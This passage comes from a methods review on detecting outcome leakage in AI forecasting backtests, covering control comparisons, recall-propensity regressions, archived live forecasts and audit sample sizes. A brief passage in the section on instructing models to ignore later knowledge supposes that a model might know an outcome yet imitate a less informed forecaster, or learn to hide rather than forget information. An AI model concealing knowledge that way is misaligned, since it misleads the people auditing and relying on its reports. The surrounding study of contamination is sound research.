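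Zhang and Stadie call this effect spillover. They divide the jump into three parts:

| Source | Contribution to the jump |
|---|---|
| Memory of the planted outcomes | 0.025 |
| Spillover onto other questions | 0.015 |
| Change also present in the copy without outcomes | 0.012 |
| Total | 0.052 |

None of the three is statistically significant by itself, so the exact split is uncertain. Zhang and Stadie expect less spillover from ordinary training, where news of later events is more varied and less concentrated. Spillover could also shrink the jump, for instance if the questions after the cutoff resolved "no" more often than the earlier ones.

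### An older test on programming problems

Before relying on a negative result, an auditor needs to know that the test can detect leakage in a real model. Programming contests are a good place to check this, because researchers have already reported signs of memorization there. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that a problem's presence on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, predicted GPT-4's success on problems from before its training cutoff but not on later ones.

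Zhang and Stadie tested two models from 2024 on 1,055 dated problems from LiveCodeBench. As controls, they used models with cutoffs in 2025, later than every problem. These controls may have memorized solutions, but the amount they memorized shouldn't change suddenly at a tested model's cutoff. Subtracting their scores from the tested models' scores removes the effect of changes in problem difficulty.

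Relative to the controls, GPT-4o's solve rate was 9.0 percentage points higher for problems from before its October 2023 cutoff than for problems from after it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference at its April 2024 cutoff was 9.5 points. Zhang and Stadie also tested each model at five other dates and found no significant difference at any of them. GPT-4o's result was similar with either control and with windows of 100 to 300 days on each side, although it was statistically significant only with windows of at least 160 days. Claude's result became marginal when they compared problems of equal difficulty.

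The same test was less successful on newer models. It found nothing at the cutoffs of GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2, and it gave GPT-5 a jump of −11.9 points, which leakage can't explain. The controls had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so they were no longer a fair comparison. The signal also depends on wording. Zhang and colleagues found that the fall after the cutoff disappeared when LiveCodeBench problems were rewritten. The two results from 2024 models are evidence only that the method can work on some models.

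### Four flagship models at their own cutoffs

For forecasting, Zhang and Stadie tested four flagship models on questions from ForecastBench's archive. The controls were MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, both with January 2026 cutoffs. As with the controls in the programming test, their training data may include the outcomes, but it shouldn't end at any of the dates below.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Jump at that cutoff | 95% confidence interval |
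|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 | −0.055 to 0.055 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 | −0.092 to 0.066 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 | −0.130 to 0.007 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 | −0.007 to 0.070 |

None of the jumps is significant, and the four models' own cutoffs didn't stand out from the other dates (p = 0.53). But for every model except DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4, the interval is wide enough to include inflation as large as 64 planted documents produced. For those two, the intervals rule out that much inflation but not smaller amounts.

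### GPT-5.5 against archived live forecasts

ForecastBench also keeps the forecasts that AI models made while its questions were still open. These forecasts can't contain leakage, because the outcomes didn't exist yet. Zhang and Stadie asked GPT-5.5 the same questions after they had resolved and compared its scores with the archived scores of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.5's advantage over the archived forecasts was 0.078 larger on questions that resolved in the 90 days before its cutoff than on those that resolved in the 90 days after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The table shows how the result changed under different choices. The last column gives the jump that Zhang and Stadie would expect if all of the change happened on 1 December 2025.

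| Test | Jump | 95% confidence interval | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 90 days on each side | 0.078 | 0.057 to 0.124 | |
| 60 days on each side | 0.087 | 0.067 to 0.218 | |
| 120 days on each side | 0.061 | 0.024 to 0.093 | |
| Cutoff moved 60 days earlier | −0.017 | −0.257 to 0.028 | 0.042 |
| Cutoff moved 30 days earlier | 0.052 | −0.075 to 0.119 | 0.070 |
| Cutoff moved 30 days later | 0.037 | 0.009 to 0.080 | 0.036 |
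| Cutoff moved 60 days later | 0.005 | −0.021 to 0.044 | 0.007 |
| False cutoff, 1 March 2026 | 0.007 | −0.020 to 0.041 | 0 |
| False cutoff, 1 April 2026 | 0.030 | 0.004 to 0.065 | 0 |

Moving the cutoff later shrinks the jump almost exactly as expected. This also makes it less likely that GPT-5.5's training data really ran to the end of February 2026, which was one possible reason for its large gap in the test of supposedly clean questions. If the model had memorized outcomes from that winter, there should be a jump at 1 March.

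The result for a cutoff 60 days earlier doesn't fit, but only 18 questions came before that date. The significant jump at 1 April is more concerning, because no jump should have appeared then. Across all their tests at dates without a cutoff, Zhang and Stadie found jumps of up to 0.048. Even the lower end of the main result's interval is above 0.048, but that result depends on only 60 questions from before the cutoff.

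They also checked two other explanations. First, some archived forecasts for the later questions were made shortly before the outcome, which would make GPT-5.5 look relatively worse after its cutoff. When they used only archived forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead, the jump grew to 0.108. They chose this restriction after noticing the imbalance but before seeing the restricted results. Second, GPT-5.5's advantage over the older models might have been changing gradually. After the cutoff, this advantage shrank by only 0.0015 a month, and correcting for it reduced the jump to 0.074.

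Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a sign of contamination at the cutoff and say they are not alleging intent. Developers normally train models on recent news, and news published up to December 2025 includes the outcomes of many questions from that autumn. Nothing in the test suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on ForecastBench's questions or misreported its cutoff. The finding is a reason not to trust the model's scores on questions from before its cutoff, but it has no bearing on its forecasts of future events.

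For GPT-5.4, a similar comparison with archived forecasts gave a jump of 0.037, with an interval of −0.015 to 0.158, so it neither establishes leakage nor rules it out.

### Why the two GPT-5.5 results differ

GPT-5.5's jump was 0.078 against the archived forecasts but only 0.034 against MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. Zhang and Stadie give two reasons for the difference. The archived forecasts are free of leakage, while the two control models may remember many of the same outcomes as GPT-5.5. The comparison with the control models is also noisier because models from different companies differ in more ways.

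Suppose memory improves the controls' scores by 0.06 on every question whose outcome is in their training data, and the questions are spread evenly over time. The controls' data covers all of the 90 days before December 2025 and about two thirds of the 90 days after. Their average inflation is then 0.06 before and 0.04 after, which makes their scores look 0.02 better on the earlier questions. Subtracting the controls' scores therefore removes 0.02 from GPT-5.5's jump.

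By this arithmetic, the controls' memory would have to produce inflation of about 0.13 per question to explain the whole difference between 0.078 and 0.034. That is twice the inflation from 64 planted documents, so leakage in the controls probably explains only part of the difference. Chance could explain the rest, since the two confidence intervals overlap between 0.057 and 0.070.

The comparison with archived forecasts deserves more weight because it has the cleaner baseline, but it compares forecasts made under different conditions. When Zhang and Stadie asked GPT-5 questions that it had already answered live, its new probabilities were 2.9 points higher on average. This difference cancels when they subtract one period's result from the other's, unless it changed around December 2025.

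### Five models and a matched control

Zhang and Stadie also applied difference-in-differences with a clean control to five models. Their main target was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They chose GPT-5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro as the control because its calibration and its scores on different sources of questions were closer to Qwen's. They fixed the rule for this choice in advance and applied it only to questions that resolved after the dividing date.

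| Model | Ordinary before-and-after gap | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.060 | 0.020 | −0.063 to 0.074 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.024 | −0.016 | −0.058 to 0.010 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.006 | −0.034 | −0.088 to 0.000 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.009 | −0.031 | −0.076 to −0.002 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.039 | 0.000 | −0.039 to 0.026 |

All five models did better on the earlier questions, but none had significant inflation after Zhang and Stadie subtracted GPT-5's change. Using Gemini as the control led to the same conclusion. They also deliberately tried GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model with a 2021 cutoff. Qwen's original gap was 0.060. Subtracting GPT-5's change removed 0.040 of it, leaving an estimate of 0.020, while subtracting GPT-3.5 Turbo's removed only 0.005, leaving 0.055. The higher estimate isn't significant either, but it shows that a poor control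 can easily make ordinary recency look like leakage.

These results are weaker evidence of clean models than they appear. Qwen's developer gives only the year 2026 as its cutoff, so Zhang and Stadie divided the questions at July 2025, which is probably in the middle of the period its training data covers. If Qwen remembered outcomes equally well on both sides of that date, the inflation would cancel out and the test would not detect it. They got similar results with dividing dates up to six months earlier and later, but those dates have the same problem.

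GPT-5 may not be a good match for Qwen either. On questions from after Qwen's release, which are clean for both models, Qwen's score fell relative to GPT-5's by 0.015 a month. The average dates of the earlier and later questions were 9.5 months apart. If the same trend had held throughout, it would have added 0.14 to the estimate, seven times the 0.020 that Zhang and Stadie found. Because they measured the trend months after the dividing date, they rely only on its direction, which would make leakage look larger than it is. But a possible correction this large leaves little confidence in the estimate.

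GLM-4.7's result is significantly negative, and DeepSeek-V3.2's is negative at the edge of significance. These results are another sign that the matching is imperfect. Zhang and Stadie suggest that GPT-5's change was too large a correction for these models.

### An independent test with economic forecasts

No other team appears to have repeated the GPT-5.5 test yet. In the closest independent work, Arunkumar and colleagues used clean controls to look for inflated accuracy in forecasts of US economic growth. Their controls came from ChronoGPT, a family of small models with a separate version for the end of each year. They gave each Federal Reserve document to the version whose training data ended the year before, so that data couldn't include what happened next. They gave the same documents to modern models, then used a statistical program to combine each model's output with economic data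 and forecast growth.

Across 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, switching from the clean models to the modern ones changed the typical forecast error by a few percent, but the test could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 9% to 13%. Which models appeared better depended on whether the researchers left out 2020 or 2021. The forecasting program also did no better than predicting the average of past growth. Fifty quarters are therefore too few to measure an effect of this size, even with a control that is clean by design, so the result doesn't rule out leakage.

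### When a score can be corrected

If an auditor has a sound estimate of the average inflation over the whole backtest, the correction is simple:

$$\text{adjusted Brier score} = \text{measured Brier score} + \text{inflation}.$$

In the example with the clean control, adding the inflation changes the suspect model's earlier score from 0.10 to 0.16. If the confidence interval for the inflation ran from 0.02 to 0.10, the adjusted score would lie between 0.12 and 0.20, before allowing for uncertainty in the measured score. For accuracy and other scores where higher is better, the auditor subtracts the inflation instead.

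Zhang and Stadie allow this correction when the scores can be compared with a clean, well-matched control on the same questions, or when the cutoff is known and the auditor can justify an assumption about how the honest scores changed further back in time. An auditor whose only evidence is a jump at the cutoff should report the jump without correcting the overall score.

In the programming test, Zhang and Stadie had to go back to a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to find a control that was clean on every problem. Comparison with that control implied inflation of 14.5 to 16.8 percentage points for GPT-4o, but the two models' results rose and fell over time in quite different ways. Extending the trend from after the cutoff was no more reliable. The estimates for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −10.5 to 17.2 points, depending on the type of curve and the length of the period, so an auditor couldn't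 tell from them whether to lower or raise the score.

Adding 0.078 to GPT-5.5's Brier score would be a mistake for similar reasons. The figure applies to questions from autumn 2025 and may include spillover. The model may remember older events better or worse. In the planted-leakage experiment, an auditor who treated the jump as the average inflation would have added 0.052 to the score when the correct amount was 0.024. When there is time to wait for new outcomes, Zhang and Stadie recommend testing on live questions, which need no correction.

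## Are forecasts better where the model can recall the outcome?

An auditor can detect leakage by comparing a model with a clean control, or by comparing its accuracy before and after the cutoff. An auditor can also compare events within one model and one period. If memory improves the forecasts, they should be most accurate for the events the model recalls best. This test requires a separate measure of how well the model recalls each event.

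### A query with only a name and a date

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) develops such a measure, and its June 2026 version applies the measure to two financial tasks. Both tasks used Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight Meta model with a stated cutoff of December 2023. In the first task, the model read a Bloomberg headline about a company and judged whether the news was good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the second, it read the opening of an earnings call, in which executives discuss results with investors, and predicted whether the company would raise or cut its capital spending.

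To measure memory, they gave the model only a company's name, its stock ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so the researchers could read off the probabilities of these three answers. They define the model's *lookahead propensity*, written $L$ here, as

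$$L = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down}).$$

A value near 1 means the model gives a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". For example, on 28 July 2020 Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date of the rise, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999.

$L$ measures how readily the model answers, not whether it is right, so a model that guesses confidently would also score highly. Gao and colleagues therefore checked the answers against actual returns. In the half of cases with the highest $L$, returns were 0.31 percentage points higher when the model confidently answered "up" than when it was evenly split between "up" and "down" (t = 3.59, where t is the estimate divided by its standard error and values above about 2 count as significant). They found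 no detectable relationship in the other half. The query contained no news, so the information about returns must have come from training.

The recall was far from perfect, though, and many of the confident answers must have been guesses. If the model had always known the direction, the figure would have been about the average size of a daily price move, which was at least 0.8 points in these data, rather than 0.31.

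$L$ averaged 0.41 for the headlines from 2012 to 2023, with a peak of 0.88 in 2020. In 2024, after the cutoff, it was below 0.0001 on all 7,806 queries. The model recalled capital spending much less often, with $L$ averaging 0.028 even before the cutoff and only 2% of cases above 0.5.

### Adding recall to the regression

Let $r$ be the next day's return in percentage points, and let $F$ be the forecast, coded as 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. The researchers estimated

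$$r = \beta_1 F + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 (F \times L) + \text{company and day effects} + \text{error}.$$

The company and day effects remove differences in average return between companies and between days. The coefficient $\beta_2$ allows returns to be higher or lower on memorable days whatever the forecast. The last coefficient, $\beta_3$, belongs to the interaction term. Collecting the terms that contain $F$ shows that a forecast one step better predicts a return higher by

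$$\beta_1 + \beta_3 L.$$

If $\beta_3$ is positive, the forecasts predict returns better where the model is more likely to recall the outcome.

| | Stock return | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 91,357 | 106,994 |
| Effect of a one-step forecast change, ignoring recall | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| Effect when $L = 0$ ($\beta_1$) | 0.141 | 0.534 |
| Interaction ($\beta_3$) | 0.162 (t = 3.64) | 0.512 (t = 2.01) |
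| Effect when $L = 1$ | 0.303 | 1.046 |

The capital-spending figures measure spending two quarters after the call, as a percentage of the company's assets. In both tasks, the forecast's effect roughly doubles from no recall to full recall, although the capital-spending result is only just significant.

Gao and colleagues find that raising $L$ by one standard deviation increases the forecast's effect by about 32% for returns and 12% for capital spending. The share of predictive power due to memory is much smaller than 12% for capital spending, because at the average $L$ of 0.028 the interaction adds only 0.014 to the effect, or less than 3% of the total. For returns, the average $L$ is almost equal to its standard deviation, so the share is still about a third.

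### Separating memory from its use

The test is based on the partial-recall formula, in which leakage moves the honest forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the outcome. Gao and colleagues write this fraction as $w = \gamma L$, where $L$ is how strongly the model remembers the outcome and $\gamma$ is how much it uses such memories when it forecasts. If $\gamma$ is zero, the forecasts are honest however much the model remembers.

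They prove that, under certain conditions, $\beta_3$ is zero when $\gamma$ is zero and positive when $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. One condition is that the forecast's effect on the outcome never falls as $L$ rises. Let $V_h$ be the variance of the honest forecasts and $V_e$ the variance of the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. For forecasts in the same units as the outcome, the effect is

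$$\frac{V_h + \gamma L V_e}{V_h + \gamma^2 L^2 V_e}.$$

The table gives its value when $V_e$ is four times $V_h$.

| | $L = 0$ | $L = 0.5$ | $L = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory half used, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Memory fully used, $\gamma = 1$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

An effect above 1 means that the forecasts were too cautious, which can happen when the model partly recalls the outcomes. If the model recalls an outcome fully and makes full use of it, the forecast equals the outcome and the effect returns to 1, the same as for an honest forecast. The regression could therefore show no interaction despite severe leakage if the model remembers each outcome either completely or not at all and fully uses what it remembers. A positive $\beta_3$ can be evidence of leakage, but a $\beta_3$ of zero does not rule it out.

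### What happened after the cutoff

Gao and colleagues repeated the regressions on outcomes from 2024, which the model should not have learned in training. The interaction was no longer significant in either task, and they conclude that memory no longer contributed to the forecasts' success.

The raw coefficients are hard to compare because $L$ varied by only a few millionths in 2024, so the estimated interactions for that year were very large. Multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of $L$ in its own period makes them comparable.

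| Task and period of outcomes | Effect of forecast, ignoring recall | Increase per standard deviation of $L$ | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns, 2012–2023 | 0.209 | 0.067 | 3.64 |
| Stock returns, 2024 | 0.436 | 0.058 | 1.06 |
| Capital spending, before the cutoff | 0.547 | 0.065 | 2.01 |
| Capital spending, 2024 | 0.230 | 0.091 | 1.35 |

On this scale, the interaction hardly shrank for returns and grew for capital spending. It lost significance because the later samples were much smaller. For returns, the 95% confidence interval in 2024 runs from about −0.05 to 0.16, which includes both zero and the earlier value. The data are too few to show whether there was a real interaction in 2024. If there was, it must have come from something other than memory of the outcome, because differences of a few millionths in $L$ can't reflect such memory.

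The stock forecasts also predicted returns about twice as well in 2024 as before the cutoff, so an ordinary before-and-after comparison would have shown no sign of memory. The 2024 result is also good evidence that the model can extract useful information from a headline without knowing what happened next.

### Are memorable cases easier to forecast?

Heavy press coverage of a company or event makes the outcome easier for a model to remember, but it could also help the model forecast without recalling the outcome, for instance by teaching it more about the company's business. Forecasts would then be better where $L$ is high even if the model never used its memory of outcomes.

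A model's recall depends strongly on how prominent the subject is. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for month-end share prices from 2014 to September 2023. Its average error was 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest.

Gao and colleagues reply that an effect of prominence should persist after the cutoff, when memory of outcomes can't help. This is a sensible check, but the 2024 results are too imprecise to show whether the effect persists. The capital-spending data even show a sign of it. Companies with a slightly higher $L$ in 2024 spent significantly more (t = 2.92), although the model had no outcomes from that year to remember. Because that regression covered only three quarters, it adjusted for industry instead of for each company, so lasting differences between companies could explain the result.

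Volatility also complicates the stock test. Suppose the model's "good" and "bad" labels are right 52% of the time on all days, and that shares move by 1% on quiet days and 4% on turbulent ones. After a "good" label, the average return is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04% on quiet days and 0.16% on turbulent days. The forecast's effect is four times as large on turbulent days, even though the labels are equally accurate. If the model also recalls turbulent days more readily, the regression will show a positive interaction even without leakage. $L$ did peak in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices unusually volatile.

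The proof rules this out by assuming that the unpredictable part of returns is equally variable at every level of $L$. The company and day effects don't solve the problem, because they adjust average returns and not the size of the response to news. An auditor could reduce the problem by dividing each return by the share's usual daily movement, and test for prominence by adding the number of news articles about each company to the regression.

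Gao and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that $L$ only measures how sure the model is of its forecast. When they controlled for the probability the model gave its chosen label, the interaction with $L$ stayed at 0.163. Their strongest evidence of memory is still the bare query, since the model couldn't infer from prominence alone whether a share rose or fell on a given day. They have weaker evidence that this memory improved the headline forecasts.

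### Exact recall of economic data

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o can often give the figure for a US economic statistic when told only its name and date. The model's stated cutoff was October 2023.

| Statistic | Average error, 1990 to September 2023 | Average error, October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
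| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 points | 0.48 points |
| GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |

Removing the date from a question doesn't necessarily prevent recall. When the researchers showed the model a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, it named the right month and year 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. For headlines from after the cutoff, these figures fell to 21% and 8%.

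Removing names doesn't completely solve the problem either. The researchers removed the names, numbers, places and dates from earnings calls held before the cutoff, and GPT-4o still identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It identified 31% of the smallest third of companies.

A failed query doesn't prove that a memory is absent, because another cue may retrieve it. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Apple's share price, its average error was 36% with only the date and 6% with the two previous month-end prices as well. This comparison exaggerates how much the cue helps recall, since anyone who knows last month's price can guess this month's fairly well. With the same help, the model's error was only 4% after the cutoff, when it couldn't recall the price. The direction of the price change is more informative, because with the earlier prices the model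 got it right 84% of the time before the cutoff and 56% afterwards, although the later figure comes from only ten months.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also told GPT-4o not to use information from after 2010 and asked it for quarterly GDP growth. They put the instruction in the user's question, in the system message (standing instructions that a developer gives a model), or in both. The table shows how often the model was right about whether growth exceeded 2.5%.

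| Place of the instruction | Right, 1990–2010 | Right, 2011–2023 | Answers and refusals, 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 and 1 |
| User's question only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 and 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 and 38 |

The paper's introduction emphasizes the first row, where the instruction made no difference to accuracy. In the other two rows, the model usually refused to answer, and was much less accurate when it did answer. The instruction clearly changed the model's behaviour, but the lower accuracy doesn't prove that the model had stopped using later information.

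A test with daily values of the S&P 500 share index gave a clearer result. For each date, the user's question included an instruction to use nothing the model knew from that day or later. The model still got the direction of the day's change right 70% of the time, compared with 81% without the instruction and 42% for dates after its real cutoff.

### Why right and wrong answers are both ambiguous

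Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no set of instructions can reveal how well a model would have forecast without later information. The quantity of interest is the answer that the same model would have given if its training had stopped at the as-of date. The researcher only has answers from the fully trained model, and each can arise in two ways:

- **The answer is right.** The model may have ignored later information and forecast well, or it may have recalled the outcome.
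- **The answer is wrong.** The model may have ignored later information and made an honest mistake, or it may have known the outcome and imitated a less informed forecaster.

The honest answer could therefore have been any of the possible answers, whatever the model said. Zhang and Stadie's theorem is a similar result about the average score of a whole backtest. The argument also applies when developers retrain a model to forget information. Unless they can inspect what changed inside the model, they can't tell whether it has lost the information or learned not to reveal it.

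This result applies only to what a researcher can prove without further assumptions. Outside knowledge can still make one explanation much more likely. Economists can't predict quarterly growth with 98% accuracy, so recall is by far the better explanation for the first row of the table. The recall-propensity test looks only for signs that memory affected the forecasts and doesn't try to recover what the model would have forecast without it.

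### Remembering an outcome without using it

Arunkumar and colleagues tested separately for memory and for its effect on forecasts. On their date-only questions about US growth from 2000 to 2024, seven modern open-weight models had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.83, where blind guessing gives 0.5. The clean ChronoGPT versions together scored 0.48 on the same questions. Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than this after correcting for the number of comparisons.

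The models mainly recalled which years had strong growth. Most years had too few differences between quarters to show whether the models also recalled individual quarters.

The researchers then tried to isolate the effect of the cutoff by comparing models that were otherwise alike. They used versions of ChronoGPT with data ending in 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2024, and three versions of a similar model, DatedGPT. A version that recalls outcomes should do better on quarters from before its own cutoff. Only two of the five versions with enough quarters on both sides of their cutoff did so. The 2019 version of ChronoGPT scored 0.51 on quarters before its cutoff and 0.70 on later ones. None of the five differences was significant, so this series can't show whether models this small recall outcomes.

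Arunkumar and colleagues had too few growth forecasts to show whether memory improved them. The typical error was between 0.9% higher and 3.4% lower with a model that could have known the outcomes than with one that could not. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the test needed the error to fall by at least 8.8% to 13.1%, depending on the model. Since the typical error was about 2 percentage points of growth, this meant a reduction of roughly 0.17 to 0.26 points.

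Reducing the typical error by 8.8% to 13.1% lowers the squared error by 17% to 24%. The same proportional change would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to between 0.166 and 0.151. A test with these limits could therefore miss a false improvement of 0.03, which is more than the best live gain over the market on ForecastBench.

The modern models may have remembered the strong years but not used that knowledge when reading a central bank's statement, or they may have used it with an effect too small to detect. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a memory test can only show that a model has later knowledge available. Researchers have to compare forecasts to learn whether the model relies on that knowledge. Similarly, in *FinCutBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall of past earnings didn't noticeably improve its forecasts of them.

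### Using later information without stating it

Training on text about later events can also affect a model's judgement without the model recalling any particular price or date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a model that judges the tone of a 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained only on earlier text might label the article optimistic, while one also trained on text about the 2008 financial crisis might label it negative.

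They also found information about outcomes in embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text. They used the embeddings of sentences that named an economic statistic and a date, but stopped before the value, to predict the missing figure. The embeddings had some predictive power for inflation and unemployment, although the model had not stated an answer.

A low $L$ therefore doesn't guarantee that a forecast is free of leakage. Llama might answer "unknown" when asked for a company's share price on a particular Tuesday but still have learned in training that the company prospered that year. The forecast effect of 0.141 at $L = 0$ may include this kind of leakage, so an auditor can't treat it as the effect without leakage.

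## How should a published forecasting score be audited?

Most tests for date leakage require the individual forecasts, but developers often publish only an average score. An audit depends on which records the developer releases and whether there are enough questions to detect a realistic amount of score inflation.

### The records an auditor needs

| Record for each question | Use in the audit |
|---|---|
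| Wording and source | Spotting questions that give away their answers, and grouping those about the same event |
| Model's forecast and the outcome | Brier score, calibration and failed bold forecasts |
| As-of date and resolution date | Placing the question before or after the training cutoff |
| Crowd forecast from the as-of date | Gain over the crowd |
| Exact model version and standing instructions | Finding the cutoff and the release date |
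| Everything the search tool returned | Looking for leaked pages |

The auditor also needs to know which questions the model failed to answer. Zhang and Stadie drop refusals and unreadable answers and report the number for each model. If a model mostly refuses hard questions, its average on the rest will make it look more accurate than it is.

Auditors need the search logs for each question even when leaks are rare, because they cannot tell from an overall leak rate which forecasts were affected. At the 1.37% leak rate measured in *OracleProto*, a system that reads 50 results per question would find at least one leak on about half of its questions, if leaks occur independently. Human reviewers found no leaks in 1,000 results that the language model had not flagged, but the rest of the sample could still contain about 30 missed leaks.

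*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends that every study describe its test design and list the ways leakage could still occur. It cites a pilot audit of 12 papers that found gaps in what researchers disclosed about their systems' costs and scaffolding (the software around the model).

### When only an average is available

Suppose a developer reports a Brier score of 0.10 on 400 questions and nothing else. The score alone allows any inflation from 0 to 0.90, but a few checks are still possible:

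- **Dates.** If every question resolved before the model's training cutoff, the test has no clean part.
- **Base rate.** If 10% of the questions resolved "yes", always answering 10% would score 0.09, so 0.10 is unimpressive.
- **Live results.** A score far better than similar systems achieve on live questions is suspicious, unless the questions were easier.
- **Sampling error.** Scores between 0 and 1 that average $B$ have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{B(1-B)}$. Here that is 0.3, so the standard error is at most 0.015 if the questions are independent.

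This formula is exact for answers marked right or wrong, but it tends to overstate the error for fractional scores, as Miller (2024) also notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

If the list of questions is public, the auditor can look up old market prices and rerun the same model version on the questions. This rebuilds most of the missing table, though the new forecasts may differ from those the developer scored.

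### How many questions an audit needs

An auditor normally calls a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, half of all estimates would fall below the threshold by chance. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84).

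Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the per-question differences between two forecasters, and $\delta$ the average difference to detect. The required number of independent questions is

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The table assumes $\sigma$ is 0.25. Its last column is for questions in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the differences within each group.

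| Difference to detect | Independent questions | Questions in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 49 | About 93 |
| 0.05 | 196 | About 370 |
| 0.02 | 1,225 | About 2,330 |
| 0.01 | 4,900 | About 9,310 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. These figures apply to a comparison of two forecasters on the same questions, such as a model and the crowd. A before-and-after comparison estimates the difference between two averages, so it needs four times as many questions in total, with half on each side. Detecting a fall of 0.02 would take 4,900 independent questions.

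Miller recommends calculating the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question before averaging, because forecasters tend to find the same questions hard. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the comparison. His worked example mistakenly gives a reduction of only a third, and the 969 questions he calculates for detecting a difference of 0.03 should be 727.

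Asking the model each question several times also makes the score more precise, up to a point. In an example by Miller with answers marked right or wrong, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An auditor who treats five answers to each of 200 questions as answers to 1,000 different questions will therefore get a standard error that is too small.

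### Questions that share an event or a month

The last column of the table is larger because related questions partly repeat one another. With $m$ questions in each group and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the variance of the average grows by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

which is 1.9 for groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) uses the same formula and shows that extra related observations have a limit. At a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand questions about one event are worth fewer than ten independent ones.

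Auditors can allow for this by calculating clustered standard errors, which treat each group as the unit of evidence. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Forecasting questions group naturally by event, since one election can settle dozens of them, and by month, since the same news affects all those that resolve at about the same time.

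Zhang and Stadie group questions by source website and month. This treats questions about the same election on Polymarket and Metaculus as unrelated. It can also leave very few groups. The 60 earlier questions in their GPT-5.5 test resolved in three calendar months and came from at most four websites, so they form at most 12 groups. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the usual clustered methods underestimate the error when there are few groups, so the interval of 0.057 to 0.124 for GPT-5.5's jump may be too narrow.

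Leaving out one period at a time can show whether a few events are responsible for a result. When Arunkumar and colleagues left 2021 out of their growth forecasts, the eight models that could have known the outcomes had errors 0.3% to 5.1% larger than the clean models' errors. Without 2020, their errors were the same or up to 7.7% smaller. A model whose training ended in 2011 also looked worse without 2021, so memory of the outcomes can't explain the swing. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend reporting the results of leaving out each period, together with the smallest effect the test could detect.

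### What a null result leaves open

Zhang and Stadie compared five models with a matched control and found no significant inflation in any of them. They calculated that the smallest inflation each comparison could detect with 80% power ranged from 0.046 to 0.098. Dividing these limits by 2.8 gives the standard errors, which can be used to calculate how often each test would detect inflation of other sizes. The table uses 0.063, the inflation from 64 planted documents, and 0.02, about the best live gain over the market.

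| Model | Detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting 0.063 | Chance of detecting 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.098 | 44% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.062 | 81% | 15% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.052 | 92% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.047 | 96% | 22% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.046 | 97% | 23% |

Even the most sensitive test would miss an inflation of 0.02 about three-quarters of the time. An auditor should therefore expect a null result at that level of leakage and can't treat one as proof that a backtest is clean.

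Once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to how much inflation they rule out. MiniMax-M3's interval ends at 0.026, so if the control was a good match, the data rule out inflation above that amount. They would still not reveal leakage that improved scores equally before and after the dividing date.

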